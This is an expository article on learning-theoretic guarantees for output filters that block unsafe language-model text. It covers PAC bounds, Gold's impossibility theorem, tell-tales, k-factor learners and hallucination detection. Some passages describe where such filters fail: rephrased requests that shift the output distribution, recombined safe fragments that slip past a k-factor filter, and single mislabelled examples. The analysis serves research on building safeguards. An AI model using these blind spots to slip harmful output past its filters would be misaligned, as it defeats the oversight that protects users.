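# Learning filters for unsafe language model outputs from few labelled examples

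## What an output filter is and what its examples show

An output filter is a procedure that reads all or the beginning of what a language model has written and either passes the text to the user or blocks it. Companies that run chatbots use these filters because training does not reliably keep a model from writing things that are false, illegal or dangerous. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) lists several forms: banned phrases, classifiers that recognise harmful content, second models that judge the first one's text, and monitors that watch a program run and can stop it. People write the simplest filters by hand, phrase by phrase. Alternatively, people can label a collection of outputs as safe or unsafe and have an algorithm learn the rule. Labels are expensive and examples of serious harm should be rare, so it matters how good a filter can be when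 it is learned from only a few labelled examples. Theorems give fairly exact answers when unsafe text can be recognised from which symbols occur and in what order, but much less when text is unsafe because of what it means or what someone can do with it.

A hand-written filter came to public notice in late November 2024, when users noticed that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT broke off whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. Ars Technica, in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), attributed this to a hard-coded filter that halts the output before it reaches the user, and listed five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Hood's name is probably the oldest entry. He is an Australian mayor who threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery, when in fact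 he had exposed the misconduct of others. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and the ban on his name may date from then. The company did not explain the list, saying only that a tool had "mistakenly flagged" Mayer's name. The New York Times reported in *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) that OpenAI fixed that entry but the other names still stopped the chatbot.

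The filter blocked a lot of harmless text. A teacher with a pupil named David Mayer could not have got ChatGPT's help sorting a class list, and the Berkman Klein Center (2024), which Zittrain directs, published a screenshot of ChatGPT responding "I'm unable to produce a response" when asked who he is. Both are examples of an over-block, a safe output that the filter blocks. The opposite error is a miss, an unsafe output that the filter passes. Fortune (2025) reported a miss in its coverage of a complaint by Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had invented a story about him that included the attempted murder of his son, mixed with correct details such as his home town. Holmen's name was not among those users had found on the filter's list.

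Calling these errors assumes that the filter had a purpose, presumably to keep false accusations away from readers. The filter made no errors if the rule was "no reply may contain these names". What counts as an error depends on the policy, so the policy has to be specified before errors can be identified.

### Strings, policies and learners

A string is any finite sequence of symbols from a fixed finite alphabet, such as the 26 letters and the space. Every output of a language model is a string. A policy divides the strings into an unsafe set, which contains everything the policy forbids, and a safe set, which contains the rest. A filter assigns "pass" or "block" to every string. Amer and colleagues call a filter sound if it never passes an unsafe string (a miss), permissive if it never blocks a safe one (an over-block), and exact if it is both sound and permissive. Either property alone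 is easy to achieve, since a filter that blocks everything is sound and one that passes everything is permissive.

A learner is an algorithm that takes examples and returns a filter. It chooses the filter from a hypothesis class, which is a set of candidate filters. One such class contains, for each string w, the filter that blocks every output containing w. The learner needs a hypothesis class to generalize to strings it hasn't seen, because examples alone only determine how to classify the strings in them.

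Two standards of success recur in the literature. The older one, identification in the limit, comes from E. Mark Gold's work in the 1960s. The learner receives an endless stream of examples that includes every member of the target set at least once, and it guesses the set after each example. It succeeds if, after finitely many examples, its guess is correct and never changes again. The learner need not know when that has happened. The other standard, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). The developer first fixes a tolerable error ε and a tolerable chance of failure δ. The learner must then return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a filter that errs on at most a share ε of the outputs from the source that supplied the examples. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*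 that the number of examples needed in Gold's setting may depend on the target and the order of presentation, whereas a PAC guarantee requires a single number that is enough for every target in the class and every source.

Identification in the limit eventually produces an exact filter, but sets no bound on how long that takes. PAC learning specifies how many examples are enough, but it allows some error, and its guarantee covers only outputs from the same distribution as the training examples. The guarantee no longer applies when a user rephrases requests to extract forbidden text, because this changes the distribution of outputs.

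### Safe-only and unsafe-only examples

Learning theorists use "positive data" to mean examples that all come from the set being learned. The term is ambiguous for filters, because a developer may have only acceptable outputs or only unsafe ones, and the two cases lead to opposite guarantees.

Suppose the set to be learned, T, belongs to the hypothesis class, and the learner always picks the smallest set in the class that contains all its examples. Then the learner's guess lies inside T, because T also contains all the examples and the smallest such set cannot extend beyond T.

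If the examples are safe-only, T is the safe set and the filter passes only outputs in the guess. Everything it passes is safe, so it has no misses, but it over-blocks every safe output not yet in the guess. If the examples are unsafe-only, T is the unsafe set and the filter blocks only outputs in the guess. It never over-blocks, but it misses any unsafe output outside the guess.

| Examples | Misses | Over-blocks |
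|---|---|---|
| Safe-only, smallest safe set that fits | None | Possible |
| Unsafe-only, smallest unsafe set that fits | Possible | None |

All of this depends on choosing the smallest set. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) point out in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* that a rule labelling everything positive is consistent with any positive sample but wrong about every point outside the target. A learner given only unsafe examples could therefore block all text without contradicting any of them.

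The class may also have no smallest set that fits the examples. Suppose the class is again "block whatever contains w", and the two unsafe examples are "abca" and "caab". The longest strings they share are "ab" and "ca", and neither of the corresponding unsafe sets contains the other. The learner can still take the intersection of all the sets that fit, which here blocks an output only if it contains both "ab" and "ca". The one-line proof still works, because T is one of the sets in the intersection, but the resulting filter is no longer a member of the class. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) calls a class "intersection-closed" if this cannot happen. Theorists often require the learner to return a member of the class, and Ben-David and colleagues note that some classes cannot be learned from positive examples under this requirement. A developer has little reason to impose it, because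 the intersection is also a good filter.

One of Valiant's algorithms follows the cautious strategy, and its bound shows how many examples that can take. Describe each output by yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains a phone number, and suppose that the safe outputs are exactly those that satisfy every condition on some unknown list, where each condition involves at most k features. The learner starts with all possible conditions of that size. No output can satisfy them all, so the filter blocks everything at first. The learner then removes each condition that a safe example violates. It never removes a condition on the true list, because every safe output satisfies those, so the filter never passes anything unsafe. If there are S conditions at the start, 2h(S + ln h) safe examples are enough to reduce over-blocking to at most 1/h of safe outputs, with probability at least 1 − 1/h.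 With ten features and one feature per condition, S is 20, and about 920 examples are enough for a 5 per cent error rate with a 5 per cent chance of failure. If the learner is instead given unsafe examples, and a list of conditions defines the unsafe set, the same procedure starts by blocking nothing, and its only errors are unsafe outputs that it fails to block.

Neither guarantee holds if T is not in the class or if a label is wrong. If an unsafe output is labelled safe, the filter will pass it. It is harder to notice that T is not in the class. Suppose a learner that looks for one banned string is given several false accusations against Brian Hood, all containing his name. The smallest fit will block outputs that contain his name together with whatever else the examples share, and it will eventually block true and harmless statements about him. A learner given only unsafe examples should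 never over-block, but this one does because no banned string defines the set of false accusations.

### How many labelled examples

Now let the learner have examples of both kinds, drawn independently from one source, and let the hypothesis class H be finite, with |H| members. The learner returns any filter in H that agrees with all m labels. Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *Theoretical Machine Learning*, prove that its error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ as soon as

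m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

We call a filter bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad filter agrees with one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad filters, so the probability that any of them agrees with all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

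If someone wrote a filter down before seeing the examples, ln(1/δ)/ε fresh labelled examples are enough to check it, or about 30 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, however large the class. The bound for a learned filter adds ln|H|/ε. Schapire and Mittal show why this term can't be left out by reasoning only about the one filter that the learner returned. The learner chose that filter by looking at the examples, so its agreement with them is no longer a matter of chance.

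If a filter bans one string of up to 10 characters over 27 symbols, there are 27 + 27² + … + 27¹⁰ candidates, or about 2.1 × 10¹⁴, and the natural logarithm of that number is 33.0. Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues (2013), in *On the Learnability of Shuffle Ideals*, count candidates in the same way for banned subsequences, whose symbols need not be adjacent. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is (33.0 + 3.0)/0.1, or 360 examples. If the developer knows that the banned string is one of 1,000 candidates, the logarithm falls to 6.9 and 100 examples are enough.

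With 20 examples and no such list, the same formula limits the error to 36/20 = 1.8. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this limit guarantees nothing. Schapire and Xi (2008), in *Theoretical Machine Learning*, describe the bound as an upper limit on the number of examples needed, so a learner with luck or a helpful source may still succeed with 20.

Other kinds of prior knowledge change the figures as well:

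| What the developer knows beforehand | Candidate filters | Examples for ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 | Limit on error after 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole filter | 1 | 30 | 0.15 |
| One banned string, from a list of 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.50 |
| One banned string of up to 10 characters, somewhere in a given 200-character output | at most 1,955 | 106 | 0.53 |
| Five banned names, from a list of 1,000 | 8.3 × 10¹² | 328 | 1.64 |
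| One banned string of up to 10 characters | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 360 | 1.80 |
| Any number of banned names, from a list of 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | 6,962 | 34.8 |

The third row is perhaps the most useful to a developer. An unsafe output of 200 characters must contain the banned string, and it has at most 1,955 stretches of 10 characters or fewer, so having one such output reduces the number of further examples required from 360 to 106. In the last row, the developer has a list of 1,000 names, but any subset of them might be banned, so the bound is nearly twenty times the one for an arbitrary short string. Whether a number of examples counts as "few" therefore depends on what the developer already knows about the form of the filter.

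The error in all these figures counts both missed unsafe outputs and blocked safe ones, weighted by how often each output occurs, so a guarantee of low error can be worthless. If one output in 1,000 is unsafe, a filter that blocks nothing has an error of 0.001, far below the tolerance of 0.1, and a random sample of 360 outputs will contain no unsafe example about 70 per cent of the time. The remedy is to draw examples only from the unsafe outputs. A filter from the class that fits 360 of those will, with the same 95 per cent confidence, miss at most a tenth of unsafe outputs. Those examples do not limit how much safe text the filter blocks unless the learner also picks the smallest set that fits them.

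## When examples of one kind are enough

A learner that always picks the smallest set that fits its examples makes only one kind of error, but those errors may never stop. A developer who has only unsafe examples would like the filter to eventually reach the exact unsafe set, so that it misses nothing. Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can do this for certain classes of sets, some of them very simple. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) survey the research that followed in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, and state the theorem for languages, which are sets of strings: no learner can identify in the limit, from positive data alone, a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. To identify a class, a learner must succeed on every language in it, in whatever order the examples arrive.

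Unsafe-only examples are enough to identify any finite list of forbidden outputs. The learner guesses exactly the set of outputs it has seen, and once every output on the list has appeared, the guess is correct from then on. Unsafe-only examples are no longer enough if the possible filters include all finite lists and even one rule that forbids infinitely many outputs, such as "block everything that contains a digit". Regular expressions, which programmers use to write many text filters, can express every finite list and this rule too, so no learner can identify every regular expression from safe examples alone or unsafe examples alone.

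### A game the learner cannot win

The proof needs only a one-letter alphabet. Let Lₙ contain the first n of the strings a, aa, aaa and so on, and let L∞ contain all of them. Suppose one of these languages is the unsafe set, and the unsafe examples arrive in the worst possible order for the learner.

The adversary shows "a" over and over until the learner guesses L₁, then alternates "a" and "aa" until the learner guesses L₂, then adds "aaa", and so on. If the learner never guesses Lₙ at some stage n, the adversary repeats the same n strings forever. That is a complete presentation of Lₙ, so the learner has failed on Lₙ. If the learner makes the required guess at every stage, then every string in L∞ eventually appears, and the learner has failed on L∞ because it received a complete presentation of L∞ and changed its guess infinitely often.

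Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives this proof for any growing chain of languages whose union also belongs to the class. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner works, so more memory, more computing power or a better rule of thumb would not help. Johnson also corrects the common misreading that the theorem shows some languages are too complex to learn. Any single language is trivially learnable by a learner that always guesses it, and an infinite class is easy to learn if no two of its languages share a string, because the first example identifies the language. The difficulty comes from how the languages in a class are related. For a filter, the obstacle is a class that always contains a slightly narrower policy fitting the same examples, rather than the complexity of a policy in itself.

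Gold's theorem does not contradict the guarantee for the smallest fit. In the game above, a learner that blocks only the strings it has seen never over-blocks, but if the unsafe set is L∞, it will always miss infinitely many strings. A learner that switches to L∞ after seeing 1,000 different unsafe strings would be right about L∞, but if the unsafe set were L₂₀₀₀, it would over-block infinitely many strings forever. No unsafe example could reveal this mistake, but a single safe example would. If the learner receives every string with its correct label, it can identify every language in the class by guessing L∞ until a safe string appears, and from then on guessing the smallest language that contains the longest unsafe string seen so far.

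### Tell-tales

The adversary wins because any finite set of examples from L∞ also fits a smaller language in the class. Dana Angluin generalized this observation in 1980. She proved that a learner can identify a class from positive data only if every language L in it has a tell-tale, which is a finite set of strings from L that is not contained in any proper subset of L in the class. In the game, each Lₙ is its own tell-tale, but L∞ has none.

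To see why, suppose a learner identifies L. Then there must be some finite run of examples after which its guess is L and no further example from L can change it. Otherwise the adversary could always find more examples that change the guess, insert the remaining strings of L between them, and keep the learner from ever settling. The strings in that run form a tell-tale. If they all belonged to a language in the class that is a proper subset of L, the adversary could show the same run and then the rest of that smaller language, and the learner would keep wrongly guessing L.

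Lange and colleagues describe a successful learner that uses tell-tales. It goes through the languages in a fixed order and guesses the first that contains all the examples so far and whose tell-tale has already appeared among them. Suppose it settles on a language M when the target is L. Then L lies inside M, because M contains every example, and L contains the tell-tale of M. By definition, no other language inside M contains that tell-tale, so L and M must be the same. For this to work, an algorithm must be able to list the strings in each tell-tale, though it need not know when a list is complete.

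### Finite thickness

Angluin also gave a condition that is often easier to check than whether each language has a tell-tale. A class has finite thickness if each string belongs to only finitely many of its languages. Every such class is identifiable from positive data, provided that an algorithm can determine which strings belong to which language.

For example, suppose the class contains, for each positive integer i, the set of all multiples of i. The number 12 belongs to only six of these sets, the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. A learner that receives 12, 18 and then 10, and always picks the smallest set containing every example so far, will guess the multiples of 12, then of 6, then of 2. Each time the guess changes, the new i is a proper divisor of the old one, so a learner that starts from 12 can change its guess at most three times. The tell-tale for the multiples of i is the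 number i alone, since any set in the class that contains i also contains all its multiples.

The general argument is similar. Under finite thickness, the first example leaves finitely many candidates. Any candidate that lacks some string of the target drops out when that string appears. The target is one of the remaining candidates and the others all contain it, so their intersection is the target. Finite thickness is sufficient but not necessary. A learner can identify the class of all finite languages, even though each string belongs to infinitely many of them. Angluin also showed that a learner can identify her pattern languages, each of which contains the strings made by filling the blanks in one template.

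Banned strings are much like the multiples. An output has only finitely many substrings, so the class "block whatever contains w" has finite thickness, and unsafe-only examples are enough to identify w. Such examples are still enough if the developer may ban any finite list of strings. That class doesn't have finite thickness, but the list is a tell-tale. Any other filter in the class that blocks every string on the list must ban some substring of each one, so it blocks everything the original filter blocks.

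Safe examples alone are not enough to learn the same class. Given any finite collection of examples from an infinite safe set, we can ban one more string that was previously safe and is longer than all of them. The new list has a smaller safe set that still contains every example, so the original safe set has no tell-tale. The k-factor learner avoids this problem by limiting banned strings to length k. Without such a limit, a developer can never rule out another long banned string from safe examples alone, but can eventually find the whole list from unsafe examples alone.

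### Judging a model from correct text alone

Two recent papers apply this theory to language models. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study whether an algorithm can detect that a model hallucinates, meaning that it produces false statements. They fix a countable domain of statements and a countable collection of candidate languages, each a possible set of all correct statements. An adversary picks one of these languages as the target K, an order in which to present all of K, and a set G of statements that the model can produce. At each step, the detector receives one more statement from K and can check whether G contains each of finitely many statements. It then outputs 1 to indicate that G lies inside K, or 0 to indicate that the model hallucinates. The detector succeeds if its outputs are all correct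 from some step on.

By their Theorem 2.1, such a detector exists for a collection if and only if the collection is identifiable in the limit from positive data.

One half of the proof turns an identifier into a detector. At step t, the detector checks the first t statements in the domain and reports a hallucination if any of them is in G but not in the identifier's current guess for K. The guess is eventually correct. If the model can produce a false statement, the search also eventually reaches that statement, and once both have happened the detector reports a hallucination at every step.

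In the other direction, the learner uses a detector to identify K. It runs the detector on each candidate language in turn, treating the language as a model's output. A candidate that lacks some statement in K is ruled out when that statement appears as an example. A candidate that strictly contains K fits every example, which is the problem in Gold's game, but the detector eventually reports that it hallucinates. The learner guesses the first candidate on the list that fits the examples so far and that the detector does not currently report as hallucinating. Only finitely many candidates come before K, so the learner eventually settles on K.

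Karbasi and colleagues use the multiples of i to illustrate the difficulty and state that no detector exists for that class. This is a mistake. Each i is a tell-tale for its multiples, so a detector does exist by their own theorem.

Neither proof depends on K containing truths, so K can instead be the set of safe outputs. An algorithm given only safe examples can then decide in the limit whether a model ever writes anything unsafe if and only if the class of possible safe sets is identifiable. This answer is about the whole model, whereas an output filter judges one output at a time. The setting also has no prompts, but a reply may be safe for one request and unsafe for another.

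The impossibility also depends on G being infinite. If the model can write only finitely many strings, a crude rule works for every collection. At step t, the rule checks the first t strings in the domain and reports a problem if the model can write one that has not yet appeared as a safe example. This rule technically applies to any real model, because real models have a maximum output length. But it clears the model only after every string the model can write has appeared among the examples, and there are about 10²⁸⁶ strings of 200 characters over an alphabet of 27 symbols. The theorem is therefore better read as a limit on generalising from safe examples than as a limit on what a finite machine can do.

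By contrast, a detector given labels of both kinds can succeed for every countable collection, provided it receives every string in the domain, each marked as inside or outside K. Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback, but the proof only involves checking G against a list of labelled strings. The detector reports a problem once it sees a string marked as outside K that belongs to G. If G contains such a string, it eventually appears on the list. Otherwise, the detector never reports a problem.

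This procedure doesn't use the strings marked as correct, so it would work just as well with a complete presentation of the unsafe set and no safe examples. Unsafe examples alone are always enough, in the limit, to determine whether a model ever writes anything unsafe, while safe examples alone are enough only for identifiable classes. However, every unsafe string must eventually appear among the examples. The detector doesn't generalise from any of them, and the paper leaves open how many negative examples a useful detector would need.

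### Examples of harm that arrive late

*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) proves a result that seems to conflict with this one. A learner receives examples of a desired language K, which a model should imitate, and of a harmful language H. Each example is labelled with the language it illustrates. Every string in either language eventually appears, and a string in both eventually appears under both labels. The safe set is the strings in K that are not in H. Even with examples of both kinds, the learner cannot in general identify this set.

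The construction uses integers in place of strings. K is the set of all integers, and H always contains 0, 2, 4 and so on. H may also contain all the negative numbers, only those from −1 down to some −a, or none, and the learner does not know which. The adversary lists the integers as examples of K and the non-negative even numbers as examples of H until the learner guesses the safe set that would be correct if no negative number were harmful. The adversary then reveals that −1 is harmful, waits for the learner to adjust its guess, reveals that −2 is harmful too, and so on.

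| Negative numbers revealed as harmful | Harmful set H | Safe set, K minus H |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 2, 4, … | All negative numbers and 1, 3, 5, … |
| −1 | −1 and 0, 2, 4, … | −2, −3, −4, … and 1, 3, 5, … |
| −1 and −2 | −2, −1 and 0, 2, 4, … | −3, −4, −5, … and 1, 3, 5, … |
| All of them, in the limit | All negative numbers and 0, 2, 4, … | 1, 3, 5, … |

If the learner stops adjusting at some stage, the adversary reveals no more harmful negative numbers, and the learner never identifies the safe set for that stage. If it always adjusts, every negative number eventually turns out to be harmful, so the safe set is 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the learner has been wrong infinitely often. This is Gold's argument applied to the harmful sets, which form a growing chain whose union is also a candidate. Because K contains every integer, its examples give no information about which numbers are harmful,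 so the learner in effect has only unsafe examples.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues attribute the impossibility mainly to missing labels, since a string outside both K and H never appears. Their model allows such strings, but this construction has none because every integer is in K. The obstacle here is that a string in K may still be harmful. The number −7 appears early as an example of K and may be labelled harmful much later. If it is safe, no label ever confirms this, and the learner sees only that it has not been labelled harmful so far. In the fully labelled setting of Karbasi and colleagues, a string marked as correct stays correct.

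The tasks also differ, because Karbasi and colleagues ask the detector to judge a given model, not to name the safe set. Even in the integer construction, an algorithm could compare a model's outputs with the growing list of harmful numbers and would eventually be right about whether the model ever produces one. So the two results are compatible. For a developer, an output that a reviewer has checked for harm is a safe example, whereas an output that no user has yet reported is only an example of K.

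### Generating safe text without identifying it

A model may not need to know the exact safe set, as long as everything it writes is safe. When there is no harmful language, this is much easier than identifying the set exactly. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for every countable collection of infinite languages, an algorithm that receives examples of the target alone can eventually produce only new strings from the target, without ever needing to identify it. The algorithm keeps a chain of ever smaller candidate languages that fit the examples, and generates from the smallest. From some point on, that candidate is the target or a subset of it.

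Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026) note in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* that this cautious algorithm may retreat to smaller and smaller parts of the target and cover only a vanishing share of it. They also consider generators that output an infinite set of strings at each step instead of a single string. Such a set can serve as a filter that passes only its members. With safe-only examples, the filter would eventually pass only safe outputs, and infinitely many of them, even for classes that no learner can identify. But it might also block almost all safe outputs.

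Adding a harmful language removes the advantage of generation over identification. Anastasopoulos and colleagues require the algorithm to produce new strings from K minus H if that set is infinite, and otherwise to output a special symbol meaning that it has nothing safe to generate. They prove that an algorithm that could always do this would make every collection identifiable, which Gold's theorem rules out. The proof runs the algorithm on two candidate languages, treating one as K and the other as H. If the algorithm finds nothing to generate, the learner concludes that the first candidate lies inside the second. These comparisons give the learner the information it lacks in Gold's game, so it can put smaller candidates before larger ones and guess the smallest that fits.

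Being able to identify both K and H is not enough either. The paper argues that the algorithm must know when no safe string is left, and that no algorithm can decide in general whether K minus H is empty. In its example, K is the set of natural numbers and H is the same set, except that H contains 0 only if a given program halts. This argument is insufficient for learning in the limit, because a learner may revise its answer and could assume that no safe string is left until it finds one. The conclusion still holds, because no algorithm can determine even in the limit, for arbitrary computable languages, whether infinitely many safe strings remain. An oracle that reports whether a difference is empty is not enough by itself, but the paper notes that it is enough when combined with identifiable collections.

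They also describe two cases where safe generation is possible without identification. In the first, every possible K contains infinitely many strings outside every possible H. The algorithm can then be cautious and take the smallest K and the largest H that fit, because there are always strings left to generate. In the second, only finitely many strings in K are harmful. Ordinary generation is then enough, because all the harmful strings eventually appear among the examples of K and the generator never repeats a string it has seen. The task is therefore easier when harm is defined narrowly, and intractable when the definition is so broad that it might cover all of K. They give "all strings containing the word bomb" as an example of a harmful language that should be easy to avoid.

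### What "in the limit" leaves open

None of these theorems specifies how many examples a learner needs, and Lange and colleagues point out that in general no algorithm can decide whether a learner has reached its final guess.

Tell-tales show how few examples can be enough if someone chooses them well. If only one string is banned, that string is the whole tell-tale, and a learner that picks the smallest language that fits the examples is correct as soon as it sees it. In a finite class of N languages, each language has a tell-tale of at most N − 1 strings, made by taking, for each smaller language it contains, one string that the smaller language lacks. But the theory doesn't limit how late those strings arrive. If the examples are random model outputs and one string in the tell-tale occurs once in a million outputs, the learner needs a million outputs on average to see it.

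The number of mistakes a generator makes can be far smaller than the number of steps before its last mistake. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes these two measures. Suppose there are two possible safe sets that share exactly a million strings. A generator can output the shared strings for a million steps and then make its only mistake when it has to choose between the sets.

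For a finite class of N infinite languages, their algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or nine for 1,000 candidates. Each language starts with a weight of 1, and the generator outputs the new string for which the languages containing it have the greatest total weight. After the next example, the algorithm sets the weight of every language that lacks the example to zero, and doubles the weight of every language that contains the example but not the generator's last output. The total weight never rises above N, because the languages containing the generator's output had at least as much total weight as those containing the example. Each mistake doubles the target's weight, so after M mistakes that weight is 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed N.

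This bound does not apply to an output filter. The generator makes few mistakes partly because it can limit its output to strings on which the remaining candidates agree, but a filter has to judge whatever the model has written, including strings on which the candidates disagree.

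## Banned strings learned from permitted fragments

Safe examples alone are enough to learn a whole list of banned strings if the developer fixes in advance how long a banned string can be. Heinz's *String Extension Learning* (2010) describes an algorithm that does this by collecting permitted fragments. Heinz was partly interested in how people learn which sound patterns their language allows, but the algorithm works with any kind of symbol.

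A k-factor is a run of k consecutive symbols, so the 2-factors of "abba" are ab, bb and ba. The learner starts with an empty list and adds every k-factor of every safe example. The filter passes an output only if all its k-factors are on the list. An output with fewer than k symbols counts as a single fragment, so the filter passes it only if the same output appeared as an example.

The learner lists only permitted k-factors, and this list determines which strings are banned. As Payne points out in *A Generalized Algorithm for Learning Positive and Negative Grammars*, permitted and banned k-factors are interchangeable for ordinary strings, because each list consists of the k-factors missing from the other. A string shorter than k can also be banned this way, by banning every k-factor that contains it.

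In Heinz's example, the alphabet is a and b, k is 2, and the safe set contains every string without bb except the single letter b. The first three examples below are Heinz's, and two more complete the list.

| Safe example | Added to the list | What the filter passes |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | Nothing |
| aaaa | aa | Two or more a's |
| aab | ab | Also one or more a's followed by one b |
| a | a | Also a single a |
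| aba | ba | Also every other string of two or more letters without bb |
| The empty output | The empty output | Also the empty output |

The filter is now exact. The order of the examples does not affect the final list, and the learner can discard each example after reading it once.

### The proof and the guarantee

The learner's guess is always the smallest set in the class that contains all the examples. If another list, G′, also passes every example, it must include every fragment of every example, and therefore all of the learner's current list, G. Any output made only of fragments in G is therefore made only of fragments in G′, so G′ passes everything that G passes.

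A finite number of examples can be enough. If we choose one safe output containing each fragment that occurs in the safe set, the resulting collection is finite, because there are only finitely many fragments of length k or less. Heinz calls this collection a characteristic sample, and it is also a tell-tale for the safe set. Once the learner has read it, the list contains every fragment that safe outputs use, so later safe examples add nothing. The learner will eventually see the whole sample in any stream that includes every safe output, so it converges. Heinz gives a sample of five strings for the example above, but the three strings "aaba", "a" and the empty output would also work.

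If some list of permitted k-factors defines the safe set, the filter never passes an unsafe string, however few examples it has seen. This is because it learns only from safe examples and guesses the smallest such set that contains them. Unlike a PAC guarantee, this holds wherever the examples came from.

The proviso is strong. Suppose the symbols are words, k is 2, and the safe examples include "the mayor went home" and "the clerk went to prison". The filter will pass "the mayor went to prison", because every pair of neighbouring words in it appears in the safe examples. If that statement is false and the policy forbids false accusations, the filter has missed a violation, and no list of banned word pairs could catch it without also blocking one of the two safe sentences. Setting k to 3 would catch this sentence, since "mayor went to" is new, but for any k, a name and an accusation can be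 more than k words apart.

Heinz gives the set of strings that may contain "ab" or "ba", but not both, as a simple example outside the class. A learner shown "ab" and "ba" separately will accept "aba". A policy that allows a chatbot to name either of two chemicals but never both in one answer has the same form.

Some useful policies, such as banning a phrase at the start of an output but allowing it elsewhere, need only a small extension. Heinz's strictly k-local languages provide it by using separate lists of permitted fragments for the beginning, interior and end of a string. The same proofs apply to these languages.

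### The price in over-blocks

With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and k = 2, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs, and the filter bans all of them until it has examples. Together, a thousand 200-word safe outputs contain at most 199,000 different pairs, or less than 0.01 per cent of the total.

Most of the 2.5 billion pairs are nonsense that won't appear in any safe output, so this percentage exaggerates the problem. But the filter passes a 200-word output only if all 199 of its pairs are on the list. If each pair in a new safe output has a 99 per cent chance of being on the list, independently of the others, the filter will pass about 14 per cent of safe outputs. It will pass 95 per cent of them only if no more than about one in 3,900 of their pairs is missing from the list.

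If N different fragments occur in safe outputs, a filter trained on m safe outputs has an expected over-block rate of at most N/(m + 1), which limits how many examples are needed. To prove this, suppose m + 1 safe outputs are drawn independently from one source, one is set aside at random, and the filter is trained on the other m. The filter blocks the output set aside only if that output contains a fragment that none of the others contains. Each fragment can be unique to at most one output, so at most N of the m + 1 outputs would be blocked if set aside. Since the output is chosen at random, the probability that it is blocked is at most N/(m + 1).

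To guarantee an expected rate of 10 per cent, a developer needs about ten times as many safe examples as there are fragments. That is about 7,300 examples for pairs of characters from an alphabet of 27, and 25 billion for word pairs if all of them were in use. A ban on "David Mayer" requires k = 11 if the symbols are characters, which gives 5.6 × 10¹⁵ possible fragments, but only k = 2 if the symbols are words.

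By the same argument, the share of safe examples that contain a fragment found in no other example is an estimate of how often the filter will block new safe outputs from the same source. Computing this share requires no further labels.

Letting symbols share properties can shorten the list of bans. *Learning with Partially Ordered Representations* (Chandlee, Eyraud and colleagues) treats a capital letter as a letter with the added property "capital", so one ban on that property replaces 26 bans on individual letters. A shorter list does not by itself reduce the number of examples needed, because the learner looks for the smallest set that fits. Fewer examples are enough if the developer allows bans only on whole categories, because one safe output with a capital letter then admits all 26. But such a filter cannot ban one name while allowing others, and if the policy requires that, the guarantee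 against misses no longer holds.

### Learning the ban from unsafe outputs

A learner can also start from unsafe outputs and look for a string that appears in all of them but in no safe output. Suppose a company wants to keep its chatbot from mentioning a secret project called Blue Heron. The learner knows only that one run of words is banned. It first receives two unsafe outputs, "the blue heron project ships in May" and "ask the blue heron project team", and then two more, "blue heron project slips to June" and "budget for blue heron doubled". It also has one safe output, "the heron stood by the blue boat".

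| Examples used | Remaining candidates |
|---|---|
| First two unsafe outputs | the; blue; heron; project; the blue; blue heron; heron project; the blue heron; blue heron project; the blue heron project |
| All four unsafe outputs | blue; heron; blue heron |
| All four unsafe outputs and the safe one | blue heron |

After two examples, a cautious learner bans the longest candidate, "the blue heron project", and would miss both later outputs. More unsafe outputs remove candidates that are too long. They can never remove "blue" or "heron", because every output that mentions the project contains both words, but the safe output removes them.

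As with banned strings of characters, one unsafe output narrows the search regardless of vocabulary size, because the banned string must be a run of words in that output. An output of 200 words contains at most 20,100 such runs. Suppose that each wrong candidate, except those contained in the banned string, has at most an even chance of appearing in another unsafe output. After 19 further unsafe outputs, the probability that any of these candidates remains is less than 4 per cent. If none remains, the longest remaining candidate is the banned string.

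The safe sample also limits how often the filter blocks safe outputs, even if the company's policy isn't a ban on one string. If ten candidates remain and the sample contains 1,000 independently drawn safe outputs, the bound for finite classes implies with 95 per cent confidence that every candidate absent from the sample occurs in at most 0.53 per cent of safe outputs.

So a developer might need about 20 unsafe examples and 1,000 safe ones, compared with billions of safe examples for word pairs, but loses the guarantee against misses. The method also assumes that the unsafe outputs all share a banned string. If the company has two secret projects, outputs about different projects may have only words such as "the" in common. The learner must then find a small set of strings that together cover all the unsafe outputs, a problem that also arises with token signatures for network worms.

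### One wrong label

The k-factor learner only ever adds to its list of permitted fragments, so it cannot recover from an unsafe output that someone has labelled safe. In Heinz's example, labelling "abba" as safe adds bb, and the filter will eventually pass every string of two or more letters. A mislabelled output of 200 words may contain 198 harmless pairs and one banned pair, but the filter will allow the banned pair in every later output.

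The opposite labelling error breaks the search for a common string just as easily. If someone marks a harmless output as unsafe and it doesn't mention Blue Heron, the learner will discard the correct candidate.

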